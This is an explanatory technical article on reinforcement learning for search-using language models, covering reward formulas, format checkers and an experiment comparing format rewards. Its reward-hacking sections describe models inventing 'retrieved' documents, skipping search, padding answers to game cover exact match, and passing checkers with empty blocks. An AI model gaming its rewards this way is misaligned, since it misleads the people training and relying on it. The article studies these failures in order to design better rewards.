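# Format rewards and reward hacking when language models are trained to search

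## How a language model is trained to search with rewards

A large language model answers questions from what it learned in training. This works poorly for recent events, private data and obscure facts, so the usual remedy is to give the model a search engine. The model then has to search at the right moment, write good queries and use the results well. Engineers can prompt the model carefully to do this, or train it to imitate worked examples, which are expensive to collect. Since early 2025, many research groups have used reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts a question many times, a program scores each attempt, and a training update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the resulting systems.

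The *policy* is the language model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing the next token (a word or a piece of one). A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a question: the model's text, its search calls, the returned documents and the final answer. The *reward* is the rollout's score. It nearly always includes an *answer reward*, which compares the final answer with a reference answer, and often a *format reward*, which depends only on whether the rollout follows a prescribed structure. The company DeepSeek made this pairing common in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its reward for mathematics, coding and logic problems was an accuracy score plus a format score, weighted equally. The format score rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between a pair of thinking tags.

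### One question from start to finish

In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show how two models they had trained to search attempted the question "Who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded?" The model is instructed to reason first, put any search query between query tags, and put the final answer between answer tags. A tag is a string with a fixed spelling that marks where one kind of text begins or ends.

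The first model, from the Qwen family, began with a plan to find the year and then the president. It wrote the query "Citibank founding year" between query tags. Generation paused at the closing tag while the software around the model extracted the query, ran it against a search index and pasted the results into the text between document tags. The model then continued from this longer text and wrote that Citibank dates from 1812. It wrote a second query, "president of the United States in 1812", and generation paused again while the software added more documents. The model then wrote "James Madison" between answer tags, which ended the rollout.

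The other model, from the Llama family, reached the answer less directly. It first put the whole question into one query, "president of united states citibank founded", which returned the year but not the president, so it then searched for the president in 1812.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a closely related system, lists the steps of the loop. The model generates tokens until it produces a closing search tag, a closing answer tag or the end-of-text token. If the new text contains a query, the program runs the search, inserts the results and lets the model continue. If it contains an answer, the program stops. If it contains neither, the program tells the model in an appended sentence that its action was wrong and that it should rethink, then lets it continue. A cap on the number of actions prevents endless rollouts; Song and colleagues allow at most eight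 retrievals.

The program runs a search only when it detects a closing tag in the model's output. If the model writes a query without the right tags, no search runs and the model doesn't get the information it needed. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for testing a format reward in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*.

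### From a score to a changed model

The reward is one number, R, for the whole rollout, and training tries to raise its average. The probability of a rollout is a long product. Each token that the model wrote contributes the probability the policy gave it, and each batch of documents contributes the probability that the search engine would return it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Differentiating that sum with respect to the model's parameters removes the search engine's terms, because the search engine does not depend on those parameters. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the general derivation, which ends in the *policy gradient*:

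∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ R(τ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, J for the average reward, E for the average over rollouts, τ for one rollout, π for the policy, aₜ for the token at position t, and sₜ for all the text before it. For every token the model wrote, training shifts the parameters to make that token more probable in that place, and scales the shift by the reward of the whole rollout.

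The same R multiplies every token's term in the update. A reward of 1 for "James Madison" reinforces the plan, both queries, the reading of the documents and any filler in between. It would also have reinforced a pointless third search. Averaged over thousands of rollouts, habits that help produce right answers should be reinforced more than habits that don't, but the update does not distinguish between a habit that caused a right answer and one that only occurred alongside it.

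The search-engine terms vanish, which is also why training uses a *loss mask* to exclude retrieved tokens from the update. The rollout is stored as a single string, so without the mask, the update would also include the retrieved passages, as if the model had written them. Search-R1 and R1-Searcher both use this mask.

Training on raw rewards is noisy, so practical algorithms subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected reward, from each rollout's reward. The result is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse than expected the rollout did. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline.

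REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, samples rollouts, scores them, subtracts a simple baseline such as the batch's average reward from each score, and then updates the model. R1-Searcher uses a later variant, REINFORCE++. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes REINFORCE++ as normalising rewards across the whole training batch. It does not group rollouts by question.

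PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come from each point in the text, so different tokens can receive different advantages. It also limits how far one update can go. With ρ for a token's new probability divided by its old one and A for its advantage, PPO maximises

min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

so that once a token's probability has moved by more than the fraction ε in the favoured direction, moving it further gains nothing. In Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the limit mattered a great deal. They tested variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where the random starting policy scores 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no clipping or other penalty the average was −0.39, dragged down by one task on which the policy ended up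 far worse than random.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the critic. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares them with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose that four rollouts of the Citibank question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every token of the successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token of the others gets about −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Now suppose instead that all four answers are wrong, but one rollout earns a format bonus of 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, so that rollout also gets an advantage of about +1.73, the same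 as if it had been the only one to answer correctly.

Many set-ups add a *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, in this case the policy from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model before training. The objective becomes

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

and β decides how much drift a given gain in reward can buy. PPO and REINFORCE++ usually subtract the penalty from the reward itself, while GRPO puts it in the loss as a separate term. The values vary widely. DeepSeekMath used a β of 0.04 and DeepSeek-R1 0.001. Song and colleagues used 0.0001 for their Llama model and 0 for their Qwen model, and Lambert notes that many recent reasoning set-ups have switched the penalty off entirely. At β = 0, no term in the objective favours ordinary readable text for its own sake. The model keeps writing readably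 only so far as the rewards depend on it.

### Scoring the final answer

Search training mostly uses short factual questions because a program can mark the answers. Nearly all of this marking uses three formulas. Each compares the prediction (the text between the answer tags) with the reference answer, after normalisation removes trivial differences such as capitalisation.

- Exact match: EM = 1 if the prediction equals the reference, otherwise 0.
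- Cover exact match: CEM = 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the prediction, otherwise 0.
- Word overlap: F1 = 2·IN / (PN + RN), where IN is the number of words the two share, PN the number of words in the prediction and RN the number in the reference.

F1 is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the share of the prediction's words that are right (IN/PN) and the share of the reference's words that the prediction contains (IN/RN). With "james madison" as the reference, the formulas give:

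| Text between the answer tags | EM | CEM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Madison | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| President James Madison | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Madison | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| It was James Madison or possibly Thomas Jefferson | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Thomas Jefferson | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact match (EM) can give zero to a correct answer because its wording differs from the reference answer. Cover exact match (CEM) only checks that the response contains the reference answer, so a response that hedges by listing several answers can get full marks. Search-R1 trains on EM alone, with no format reward. R1-Searcher trains on F1, and its evaluation uses both CEM and GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

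### The R1-Searcher experiment

Song and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruct model, which has also been trained to follow instructions. Neither model received worked examples of searching before reinforcement learning began. The questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two collections of multi-hop questions. Answering a multi-hop question, such as the Citibank question, requires facts from more than one place.

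Training had two stages. The first used 350 questions and rewarded the model for searching and for using the correct format, whether or not its answer was right. The second used 8,148 questions, no longer rewarded searching, scored answers by F1 and penalised incorrect format. Song and colleagues had chosen these 8,148 questions for their difficulty. A similar Qwen model with access to search had needed 10 to 20 attempts to get 3,648 of them right, and more than 20 for the other 4,500. Each question had 16 rollouts. The retriever, BGE-large-en-v1.5, searched the English Wikipedia as of 2019, split into 29 million passages of 100 words, for the passages closest in meaning to the query.

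On HotpotQA, the trained Qwen model reached a CEM of 65.4%, against 46.8% for the strongest competitor, ReARTeR running on GPT-4o-mini. On Musique, which was not used in training, it scored slightly lower, at 28.2% against 29.6%. Song and colleagues also trained the Llama model once with GRPO and once with REINFORCE++, and the average CEM over three test sets was nearly the same, at 59.0% and 58.9% respectively. GRPO did better on the one test set from outside the training data, and REINFORCE++ did better on the other two.

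### Reward hacking, and why search invites it

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward through behaviour that does not serve the reward's intended purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy for the true reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all possible stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning it is the same for everything. A real training run visits very few of these policies, so the theorem does not predict any particular hack, but it is a reason not to expect an imperfect reward to be safe by design.

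Search training is meant to produce a model that finds things out, but the program that computes the reward has only the text of the rollout and a final string, and neither records whether the model learned anything from a document. Suppose four rollouts all end in "James Madison". In the first, the model searched twice and read the answer off the results. In the second, it skipped the search and relied on memory. In the third, it wrote passages about Citibank itself. In the fourth, it ran both searches but would have answered "James Madison" whatever they returned. EM gives all four a 1, and the update strengthens all four. A format reward can penalise some of these rollouts when the tags reveal the problem, but tags cannot show whether a search informed the answer.

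Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a reward that checks only final answers encourages models to guess, fabricate reasoning and misuse tools. They don't measure this effect, but the R1-Searcher baselines suggest how much reward a model can get without searching. Without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a CEM of 20.8% on the HotpotQA test questions and 32.6% on the 2WikiMultiHopQA test questions. Its score is probably lower on the training questions, which Song and colleagues selected for being hard.

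Their own training runs went wrong in four ways, and they tightened the format rules step by step in response. They don't report how often each problem occurred. They also put all four under one heading, although the nonsensical output looks less like reward hacking than like *training collapse*, a sudden loss of performance that often comes with unreadable text.

- The model wrote "retrieved" documents itself, between document tags, without having issued a query.
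- The base model, trained with the KL penalty at 0, sometimes produced nonsense late in training and stopped following the prescribed format.
- The Llama model, when training left out stage one, bypassed retrieval entirely and answered straight away.
- With CEM as the answer reward, the model often gave overlong answers that contained the correct one among extraneous material.

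## What a format checker accepts and rejects

Song and colleagues worded their format rules as plain sentences, which don't specify how a program would apply them. In the appendix to their *Empirical Study*, Jin and colleagues print the code of their *format checker*, the program that decides whether a rollout follows the prescribed structure. It is a short function that takes the rollout as a single string and returns true or false, with a message that gives the reason for a failure. Only the true or false enters the reward, so one stray word between two blocks lowers a rollout's reward as much as having no tags at all.

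The format has four kinds of block, each with an opening and a closing tag. A think block holds reasoning, a search block holds a query, an information block holds the returned documents, and an answer block holds the final answer. Below, `think[...]` stands for a think block with both of its tags, `search[...]` for a search block, and so on.

### How the code works

The function first finds the model's own text. A chat model reads a conversation as one long string, with markers that show whose turn is starting. The function looks for the marker that opens the assistant's turn and discards everything up to and including it. If there is no such marker, the function returns false. It needs this step because the prompt can contain tags too. The prompt that Jin and colleagues wrote for the original Search-R1 explains the format to the model and includes all four pairs of tags. A checker that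 started at the top of that prompt would find ordinary instructions outside any block and reject every rollout.

Next, the function counts the opening and closing tags of each of the four kinds and returns false if the two counts differ for any kind.

Then it splits the text at every tag and goes through the pieces in order. A variable called the state records how far the rollout has got. Each tag is legal only in certain states, and a legal tag moves the rollout on to a new one:

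| Tag | Legal in state | New state |
|---|---|---|
| opening think | start, information | in_think |
| closing think | in_think | after_think |
| opening search | after_think | in_search |
| closing search | in_search | after_search |
| opening information | after_search | in_information |
| closing information | in_information | information |
| opening answer | after_think | in_answer |
| closing answer | in_answer | end |

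The "information" state means that an information block has just closed. The function returns false for any other combination of tag and state. Text between tags can be anything if it is inside a block, but must be whitespace if it is outside one. After the last piece, the function returns true if the state is "end" and false otherwise.

All of this amounts to one pattern:

think, (search, information, think) repeated any number of times, answer

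A rollout with no search has two blocks, a rollout with one search has five, and the two-search Citibank rollout would have eight. The checker sets no upper limit on searches.

The counting step is redundant. The state check already requires every opening tag to be followed by its own closing tag before any other tag appears, and the last tag to close the answer. A rollout with unequal numbers of opening and closing tags fails that check anyway, so counting only makes the checker exit earlier and give a clearer error message.

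### Five rollouts traced by hand

The verdicts below come from tracing the printed code by hand. Jin and colleagues do not report them. All five rollouts attempt the Citibank question from the previous section.

The plainest case is a correct search, cut down here to one query:

`think[I need the founding year.] search[Citibank founding year] information[Citibank was founded in 1812.] think[Madison was president then.] answer[James Madison]`

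The counts agree. The state goes from start to after_think, after_search, information, after_think and end, and the checker accepts.

Now suppose that the model writes a document without asking for one:

`think[I need the founding year.] information[Citibank was founded in 1812, under President Madison.] think[So it was Madison.] answer[James Madison]`

The counts match here too, but the checker rejects the rollout because the opening information tag arrives in the state after_think and is legal only in after_search. Song and colleagues saw this behaviour in their own training, and a rule about tag order is enough to catch it.

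In another rollout, the model skips the search and answers from memory:

`think[Citibank dates from 1812, so it was Madison.] answer[James Madison]`

The checker accepts a response that answers without searching, which is consistent with the instructions. The Search-R1 prompt allows the model to answer directly if it needs no outside knowledge. Jin and colleagues deliberately limited the prompt to structure, and they name forced searching as one of the biases they wanted to avoid.

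Blocks can also be empty:

`think[] search[] information[Citibank is an American bank.] think[] answer[James Madison]`

The checker accepts empty blocks of all four kinds, because the code skips any piece that contains only whitespace before it checks the state. The shortest rollout that passes is `think[] answer[]`, which is four tags with nothing between them. The Search-R1 prompt illustrates the answer block with the placeholder "xxx", and a model that copied the placeholder would also pass.

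The last rollout is the same as the correct search, except that the search engine returns a page about web markup whose text contains an opening search tag. The checker counts two opening search tags and one closing tag, so it rejects the rollout. If the page contained a complete pair, the counts would agree, but the walk would fail because an opening search tag is illegal inside an information block.

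The loss mask keeps the retrieved page out of the update, so the reduced reward in that rollout applies to the model's reasoning and query, even though the model did nothing wrong. This should be rare with encyclopedia text. In the format experiments, Jin and colleagues insert three passages of about 200 tokens per search, which leaves little text that could break the format by accident. The problem would matter more for a model that searches programming forums. The software could avoid it by altering any angle brackets in a document before inserting it.

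### Searches that run but fail the check

Jin and colleagues wanted the format reward to prevent failed searches, but their checker demands a good deal more than a working query. In the Search-R1 loop, the software only looks for a query between search tags in the newly generated text, and it doesn't matter what stands around them. The following rollouts all get their search results and all fail the check:

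- The model reads one set of documents and immediately issues another query, with no think block in between.
- The model puts a query inside a think block that it has not closed yet.
- The model writes "Let me check." between a think block and a search block.

The prompt tells the model to reason every time it gets new information, so the checker requires a think block after each set of documents. It checks only for the tags, so an empty think block passes. A model that goes straight from one result to a follow-up query fails, even if the query is sensible.

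The checker can also accept a rollout containing the kind of failed search that the format reward is supposed to discourage. It recognises only the exact lower-case tags. If the model writes its query inside a think block, between search tags with a capital S, the software doesn't detect the query and no search runs. The checker treats those tags as ordinary text, which is allowed inside a think block, so the rollout passes as long as an answer follows.

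A rollout can fail the format check because of text that the software adds. After an invalid action, the Search-R1 loop appends a "rethink" sentence that has no tags. If the later experiments kept this sentence and a model stopped after closing a think block, the sentence would fall between two blocks, and the rollout would fail however well the model searched and answered afterwards. If the model stopped in the middle of a think block, the sentence would count as part of the reasoning and would not cause a failure. The cap on actions can also make a rollout fail. A rollout that uses its last action on a search ends in the state "information", and the checker rejects it as incomplete.

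A rejection is weaker evidence of bad behaviour than it looks. The model may have invented a document, but it may also have left out a think block or retrieved a web page whose text happened to trigger the rejection. The reward does not distinguish between these cases.

### The rules in R1-Searcher and ReSearch

For the second stage of R1-Searcher's training, Song and colleagues set three format rules:

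1. The reasoning goes between think tags and the final answer between answer tags, and the answer block may contain only the short final answer.
2. The output must not contain garbled or unreadable text.
3. To search, the model must put a query between query tags, and it may not produce documents without calling the search engine.

These rules address every problem they had met in training except skipped retrieval, which they left to the search reward in stage one.

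In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters to search, with a loop much like Search-R1's. They describe their format check in one sentence, as mainly testing whether the tags are correct and whether the answer contains a box, the LaTeX command `\boxed{}` that mathematicians use to frame a result. Their prompt shows the model an answer block with a phrase such as "The final answer is", followed by the box.

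The box and R1-Searcher's short-answer rule both mark which words the scoring program should compare with the reference. Song and colleagues forbid everything else inside the answer block, while Chen and colleagues let the model write a full sentence there and score only what is in the box. The box leaves more room for explanation, but either format can still contain more than one answer, such as "James Madison or Thomas Jefferson".

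A checker also works only with the prompt it was written for. ReSearch puts its documents between result tags, whereas Search-R1 uses information tags. The checker from the *Empirical Study* does not recognise result tags, so it would treat correctly formatted ReSearch documents as stray text after a query and reject the rollout. ReSearch also lets the model write until it produces an end-of-text token, while Search-R1 stops at the closing answer tag. A model trained in the ReSearch loop can therefore add a remark after its answer, and the *Empirical Study* checker would reject that rollout too.

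### What a program can decide from the text

A pattern match can fully check the rules about tags and order. It can also check some things that the printed checker ignores. For example, two more lines of code would reject empty blocks, though a model could get past them by writing a single full stop.

A length limit on the answer is nearly as easy to program, but somebody has to choose the number. A two-word limit would accept "James Madison" but reject longer correct answers, such as the full title of a film or a list of names. A limit can stop padding, but it doesn't rule out short hedges such as "Madison or possibly Jefferson", which would pass a five-word limit.

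Readability is harder to check. A pattern can find some kinds of nonsense, such as one phrase repeated fifty times or a burst of characters from an unexpected alphabet. It will miss grammatical sentences that mean nothing, and it may reject a passage that correctly quotes a Chinese or Arabic name. A better check needs some model of the language, such as a second language model that rates the text, but this takes more compute and gives the trained model another imperfect score to exploit. The printed checker accepts garbled text as long as it is inside a block.

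R1-Searcher's rule about documents requires that a query come before them and that they come from the search engine. A pattern match can check only the first requirement. Suppose that, in the accepted rollout with the correct search, the model had written the sentence about 1812 itself, between information tags, right after its query. The string would be identical, so the checker would have to accept it too. Whether the model can do this depends on the software, which normally takes over at the closing search tag.

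To apply the loss mask, Search-R1 labels every token 1 if the model generated it and 0 if it came from retrieval. A checker with access to those labels could require every token inside an information block to be labeled 0, but the printed function receives only the text.

Neither the text nor the labels are enough to tell whether the model used the documents. To find out, somebody would have to replace the documents with different ones at the point where they arrived, let the model continue several times, and see whether its answers change.

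| Question about a rollout | What it takes to decide |
|---|---|
| Are the blocks in the permitted order? | the text |
| Is there anything in the blocks? | the text |
| Is the answer short? | the text and a chosen limit |
| Is the writing readable? | a language model or a human reader |
| Did the search engine supply the documents? | a record kept by the software |
| Did the documents affect the answer? | further runs with other documents |

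The printed checker covers only the question in the top row, so a pass does not show who wrote a block, whether it has any content, or whether the model used it.

A correct format is useful because it lets other programs locate the parts of a rollout. Jin and colleagues tested an additional reward for good search results, given when the reference answer appears in the retrieved passages, and they could extract those passages only from rollouts in the correct format. This reward depends on the text inside the information blocks, which the format checker does not check. For the Citibank question, it would show only that the words "James Madison" appeared in the retrieved passages.

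## How the format score is combined with the answer score

A format checker returns true or false, while an answer score such as exact match or F1 is a number from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning requires a single number as the reward, so the designer of a training run must decide how much a failed check should lower it. With too small a penalty, the model may never learn to call the search engine properly, but too large a penalty punishes rollouts that searched well and merely left out a think block. Below, a *well-formed* rollout passes the check and a *malformed* rollout fails it.

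Most systems either average the two scores, subtract a penalty when the format is wrong, or ignore the format and reward only the answer.

### Averaging the two scores

In the *Empirical Study*, Jin and colleagues use a reward with four cases and one adjustable weight, λ_f, between 0 and 1:

- 1 if the answer is right and the rollout is well-formed
- 1 − λ_f if the answer is right and the rollout is malformed
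- λ_f if the answer is wrong and the rollout is well-formed
- 0 if the answer is wrong and the rollout is malformed

"Right" means an exact match. Written as one formula, this is a weighted average:

R = (1 − λ_f) · EM + λ_f · format

where "format" is 1 for a well-formed rollout and 0 for a malformed one. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which trains a model to search with images as well as text, includes a comparison run whose reward is 90% outcome and 10% format. That is the same formula with λ_f = 0.1. DeepSeek-R1's equally weighted sum corresponds to λ_f = 0.5, apart from the overall scale.

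Jin and colleagues include the format in the reward because a query in the wrong tags never reaches the search engine. The format bonus also gives the model something to learn from before it can answer many questions.

The weight λ_f determines which of two flawed rollouts training favours. A right answer in a bad format scores 1 − λ_f, and a wrong answer in a good format scores λ_f. The right answer scores higher when λ_f is below 0.5, the two tie at 0.5, and the wrong answer scores higher above 0.5. Suppose that in one rollout of the Citibank question, the model reads its first set of documents, sends a second query without a think block in between, and correctly answers "James Madison". In another, it never searches and guesses "Thomas Jefferson" with perfect tags. With λ_f at 0.2, the correct rollout scores 0.8 and the guess 0.2. With λ_f at 0.8, the guess scores 0.8 and the correct rollout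 0.2.

### A penalty larger than any answer is worth

In the second stage of R1-Searcher's training, Song and colleagues add a penalty to the F1 score:

R = F1 + P, with P = 0 if the format is correct and P = −2 if it is not

F1 lies between 0 and 1, so a well-formed rollout scores between 0 and 1 and a malformed one between −2 and −1. The best malformed rollout therefore scores one point below the worst well-formed one. Any penalty larger than 1 would give the same ranking. With a penalty of exactly 1, a perfect answer in a bad format would tie with a completely wrong answer in a good format.

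Song and colleagues apply the same format rules as in their first stage, which already rewarded correct format. The model has therefore had some practice before the −2 penalty applies, so the penalty probably serves mainly to keep it from returning to incorrect formatting. The rules also ban unreadable text. For the Qwen model, which was trained without a KL penalty, this ban was the only part of the reward that directly discouraged such text.

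*DeepResearcher* (2025), which also trains on F1, replaces the whole score with −1 when the format is wrong. Malformed rollouts still rank last, but they all get the same score whatever they answered. So when every rollout of a question is malformed, the score can't separate better answers from worse ones, whereas R1-Searcher's formula still can.

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) penalizes malformed tool calls more harshly than Search-R1 does. If a call violates the required structure, the software ends the rollout immediately and assigns a penalty of −α. In the Search-R1 loop, the software responds to the same kind of mistake by adding the "rethink" sentence and letting the model try again.

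With a larger format penalty, a correct answer loses more reward when the checker raises a false alarm. The previous section described a rollout that fails the format check because a retrieved web page contains a search tag. Under the four-case reward with λ_f = 0.2, the reward for a correct answer in that rollout drops from 1 to 0.8. With the same checker and R1-Searcher's formula, it would drop from 1 to −1, below the reward for a rollout that answered "Thomas Jefferson" without looking anything up.

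### Rewarding the answer alone

The original Search-R1 uses exact match as its only reward. Jin and colleagues left out a format reward because their trained model already kept to the structure well, and they deferred more complex format rewards to future work. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a second language model in place of the search engine when training models to search. They use F1 alone, also because the model consistently produced well-formed responses without explicit supervision.

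The answer score already depends indirectly on the format. A rollout without answer tags scores 0. One with bad search tags retrieves no documents, so it usually gets the answer wrong unless the model already knows it. The answer score therefore penalises the format errors that do damage and ignores most of the harmless ones. Using it alone also means that a model can't earn a separate format bonus with a wrong answer.

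This indirect pressure is weak when a model almost never answers correctly, because exact match then gives it almost no information about tags or anything else. Both teams saw good structure in their runs, but that doesn't settle whether a format reward would have produced it sooner or made the final models better.

The table compares the rewards for a completely right answer and a completely wrong one. In the "right, malformed" row, the scoring program can still extract the answer.

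| Rollout | EM alone | Four-case, λ_f = 0.2 | Four-case, λ_f = 0.8 | F1 with −2 penalty | F1, or −1 if malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well-formed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, malformed | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, well-formed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, malformed | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

### What GRPO makes of these numbers

In GRPO, a rollout's reward matters only relative to the rewards of the other rollouts for the same question. If five rollouts all give wrong answers, three of them are well-formed, and λ_f = 0.4, the rewards are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.24 and the standard deviation is about 0.196, so each well-formed rollout gets an advantage of (0.4 − 0.24) / 0.196, or about +0.82, and each malformed one gets about −1.22.

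No rollout answered correctly, so this update teaches structure alone. It also strengthens everything else in the three well-formed rollouts, including their wrong answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation again cancels the size of the bonus, so any λ_f above 0 gives these advantages. R1-Searcher's penalty would give the same advantages under GRPO, because rewards of 0, 0, 0, −2 and −2 normalise to +0.82 and −1.22. With exact match alone, all five rewards are 0, so the model learns nothing from the question.

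The weight starts to matter when a group contains right answers as well. Suppose that one of the five rollouts is right and well-formed, three are wrong and well-formed, and one is wrong and malformed. Applying the GRPO formula to each reward gives these advantages:

| Reward | Right, well-formed | Wrong, well-formed (three) | Wrong, malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM alone | +2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
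| Four-case, λ_f = 0.2 | +1.95 | −0.34 | −0.92 |
| Four-case, λ_f = 0.8 | +0.92 | +0.34 | −1.95 |
| F1 with −2 penalty | +1.22 | +0.20 | −1.84 |
| F1, or −1 if malformed | +1.58 | 0 | −1.58 |

With λ_f at 0.8 or with the −2 penalty, the three wrong answers get a *positive* advantage, because the malformed rollout has pulled the average down below them. For the four-case reward, there is a simple condition for this. Let r be the number of right, well-formed rollouts in the group and m the number of wrong, malformed ones, and let all the others be wrong and well-formed. A wrong, well-formed rollout beats the group's mean when

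λ_f > r / (r + m)

With one right rollout and one malformed one, the threshold for the format weight is 0.5. With one right and three malformed, it falls to 0.25, so even a weight of 0.4 would reinforce well-formed wrong answers. Training with the −2 penalty reinforces them when r < 2m, where r is the number of right rollouts and m is the number of malformed ones. Early in training, when right answers are scarce and bad formatting is common, either reward will often push the model towards well-formed wrong answers. This is partly intended, because it is how the model learns the format.

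When every rollout in a GRPO group is well-formed, the format reward has no effect on the advantages. The four-case rewards are then 1 for right answers and λ_f for wrong ones, and normalisation turns them into the same advantages that exact match alone would give. A format reward in GRPO therefore acts mostly at the start of training, and later only in groups that contain a malformed rollout. R1-Searcher uses REINFORCE++, which normalises over the whole batch, so even a few malformed rollouts affect the advantages for every question.

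PPO doesn't divide advantages by the spread of rewards within a group. Among well-formed rollouts, a right answer gets a reward 1 − λ_f higher than a wrong one, so raising λ_f from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts that difference from 0.8 to 0.2. Some implementations rescale PPO's advantages across the batch, which would offset part of this reduction.

### Testing the format reward on six models

The *Empirical Study* contains the most direct test. Jin and colleagues trained base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using PPO and GRPO. For each of the twelve combinations, they compared a run on exact match alone with a run on the four-case reward.

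The training questions came from Natural Questions, a single-hop set, and from HotpotQA. GRPO used groups of five, and training lasted up to 600 steps. If the reward collapsed, training was stopped early and the last checkpoint before the collapse was evaluated. λ_f was tried at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the best value was kept for each model size, which was 0.2 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.4 for the 7B models. Both are below 0.5, so a right answer in a bad format earned more reward than a wrong answer in a good one.

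The scores below are exact match, averaged over seven question sets, three of them single-hop and four multi-hop.

| Model | Algorithm | EM alone | With format reward | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | PPO | 0.303 | 0.389 | +8.6 |
| 3B base | GRPO | 0.312 | 0.382 | +7.0 |
| 3B instruct | PPO | 0.325 | 0.334 | +0.9 |
| 3B instruct | GRPO | 0.336 | 0.319 | −1.7 |
| 7B base | PPO | 0.431 | 0.434 | +0.3 |
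| 7B base | GRPO | 0.350 | 0.420 | +7.0 |
| 7B instruct | PPO | 0.385 | 0.370 | −1.5 |
| 7B instruct | GRPO | 0.396 | 0.378 | −1.8 |
| 14B base | PPO | 0.479 | 0.459 | −2.0 |
| 14B base | GRPO | 0.462 | 0.491 | +2.9 |
| 14B instruct | PPO | 0.433 | 0.456 | +2.3 |
| 14B instruct | GRPO | 0.446 | 0.471 | +2.5 |

Jin and colleagues write that the format reward "consistently improves final model performance, particularly for base LLMs". Their results support the claim about base models better than the word "consistently". Base models gained 4.0 points on average and instruct models 0.1, but the score rose in eight of the twelve pairs and fell in four, one of which used a base model. If the reward had no effect and each change were a coin flip, eight or more rises would still occur about 19% of the time. In their conclusion, they claim only that format rewards play an important role "in certain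 scenarios".

The three large gains are hard to dismiss. With the format reward, the 3B base model trained with PPO scored only 2.0 to 2.4 points higher on the single-hop sets, but its multi-hop scores rose by 8.7 points on HotpotQA, 11.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 10.1 on Musique and 23.5 on Bamboogle, where the model without the format reward scored only 0.088. Multi-hop questions usually need several searches in a row, so this fits Jin and colleagues' explanation that base models follow instructions too poorly to call the search engine reliably, and that the format reward makes up for some of that.

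It may also help explain why Search-R1's models seemed not to need a format reward. A model can put one search and an answer in well-formed tags without having learned to search again when the first results aren't enough. This is a guess, since the scores aren't broken down by number of searches.

The losses are smaller and harder to interpret. The 7B instruct model with PPO fell from 0.414 to 0.317 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while its average on the other six sets barely changed. The 14B base model with PPO scored lower on all four multi-hop sets, where the 3B base model had gained the most, and dropped 6.0 points on one of them, Bamboogle.

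### How much weight the scores can bear

Each score in the table is a single figure, with no measure of how much it would vary between runs. A later experiment gives some idea of that variation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model three times on each of three rewards, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the questions and the sampling of the rollouts. At the same stage of training, the best and worst seeds for the same reward differed by 3.0 to 5.2 points. Nine of the twelve changes in the table are smaller than 3 points. The variation could be different for models with 3B to 14B parameters, but a gain of 0.9 or a loss of 1.5 means little without repeat runs.

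The choice of λ_f also biases the comparison. Four settings were tried for the format reward and only one for exact match, which favors the format reward. On the other hand, each model size uses a single λ_f for base and instruct models and for both algorithms, so a value that suits one combination may be wrong for another. The 7B models had the highest weight, 0.4, and both 7B instruct runs did worse with the format reward, which a lower weight might have prevented.

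Jin and colleagues also varied the weight λ_f for the 7B base model trained with PPO. Larger weights made the training reward converge faster. A small weight did little for final performance, and an excessively large one reduced it, which they attributed to overfitting to the format reward. But the format reward improved this model's performance with PPO by only 0.3 points, so even the best weight made almost no difference.

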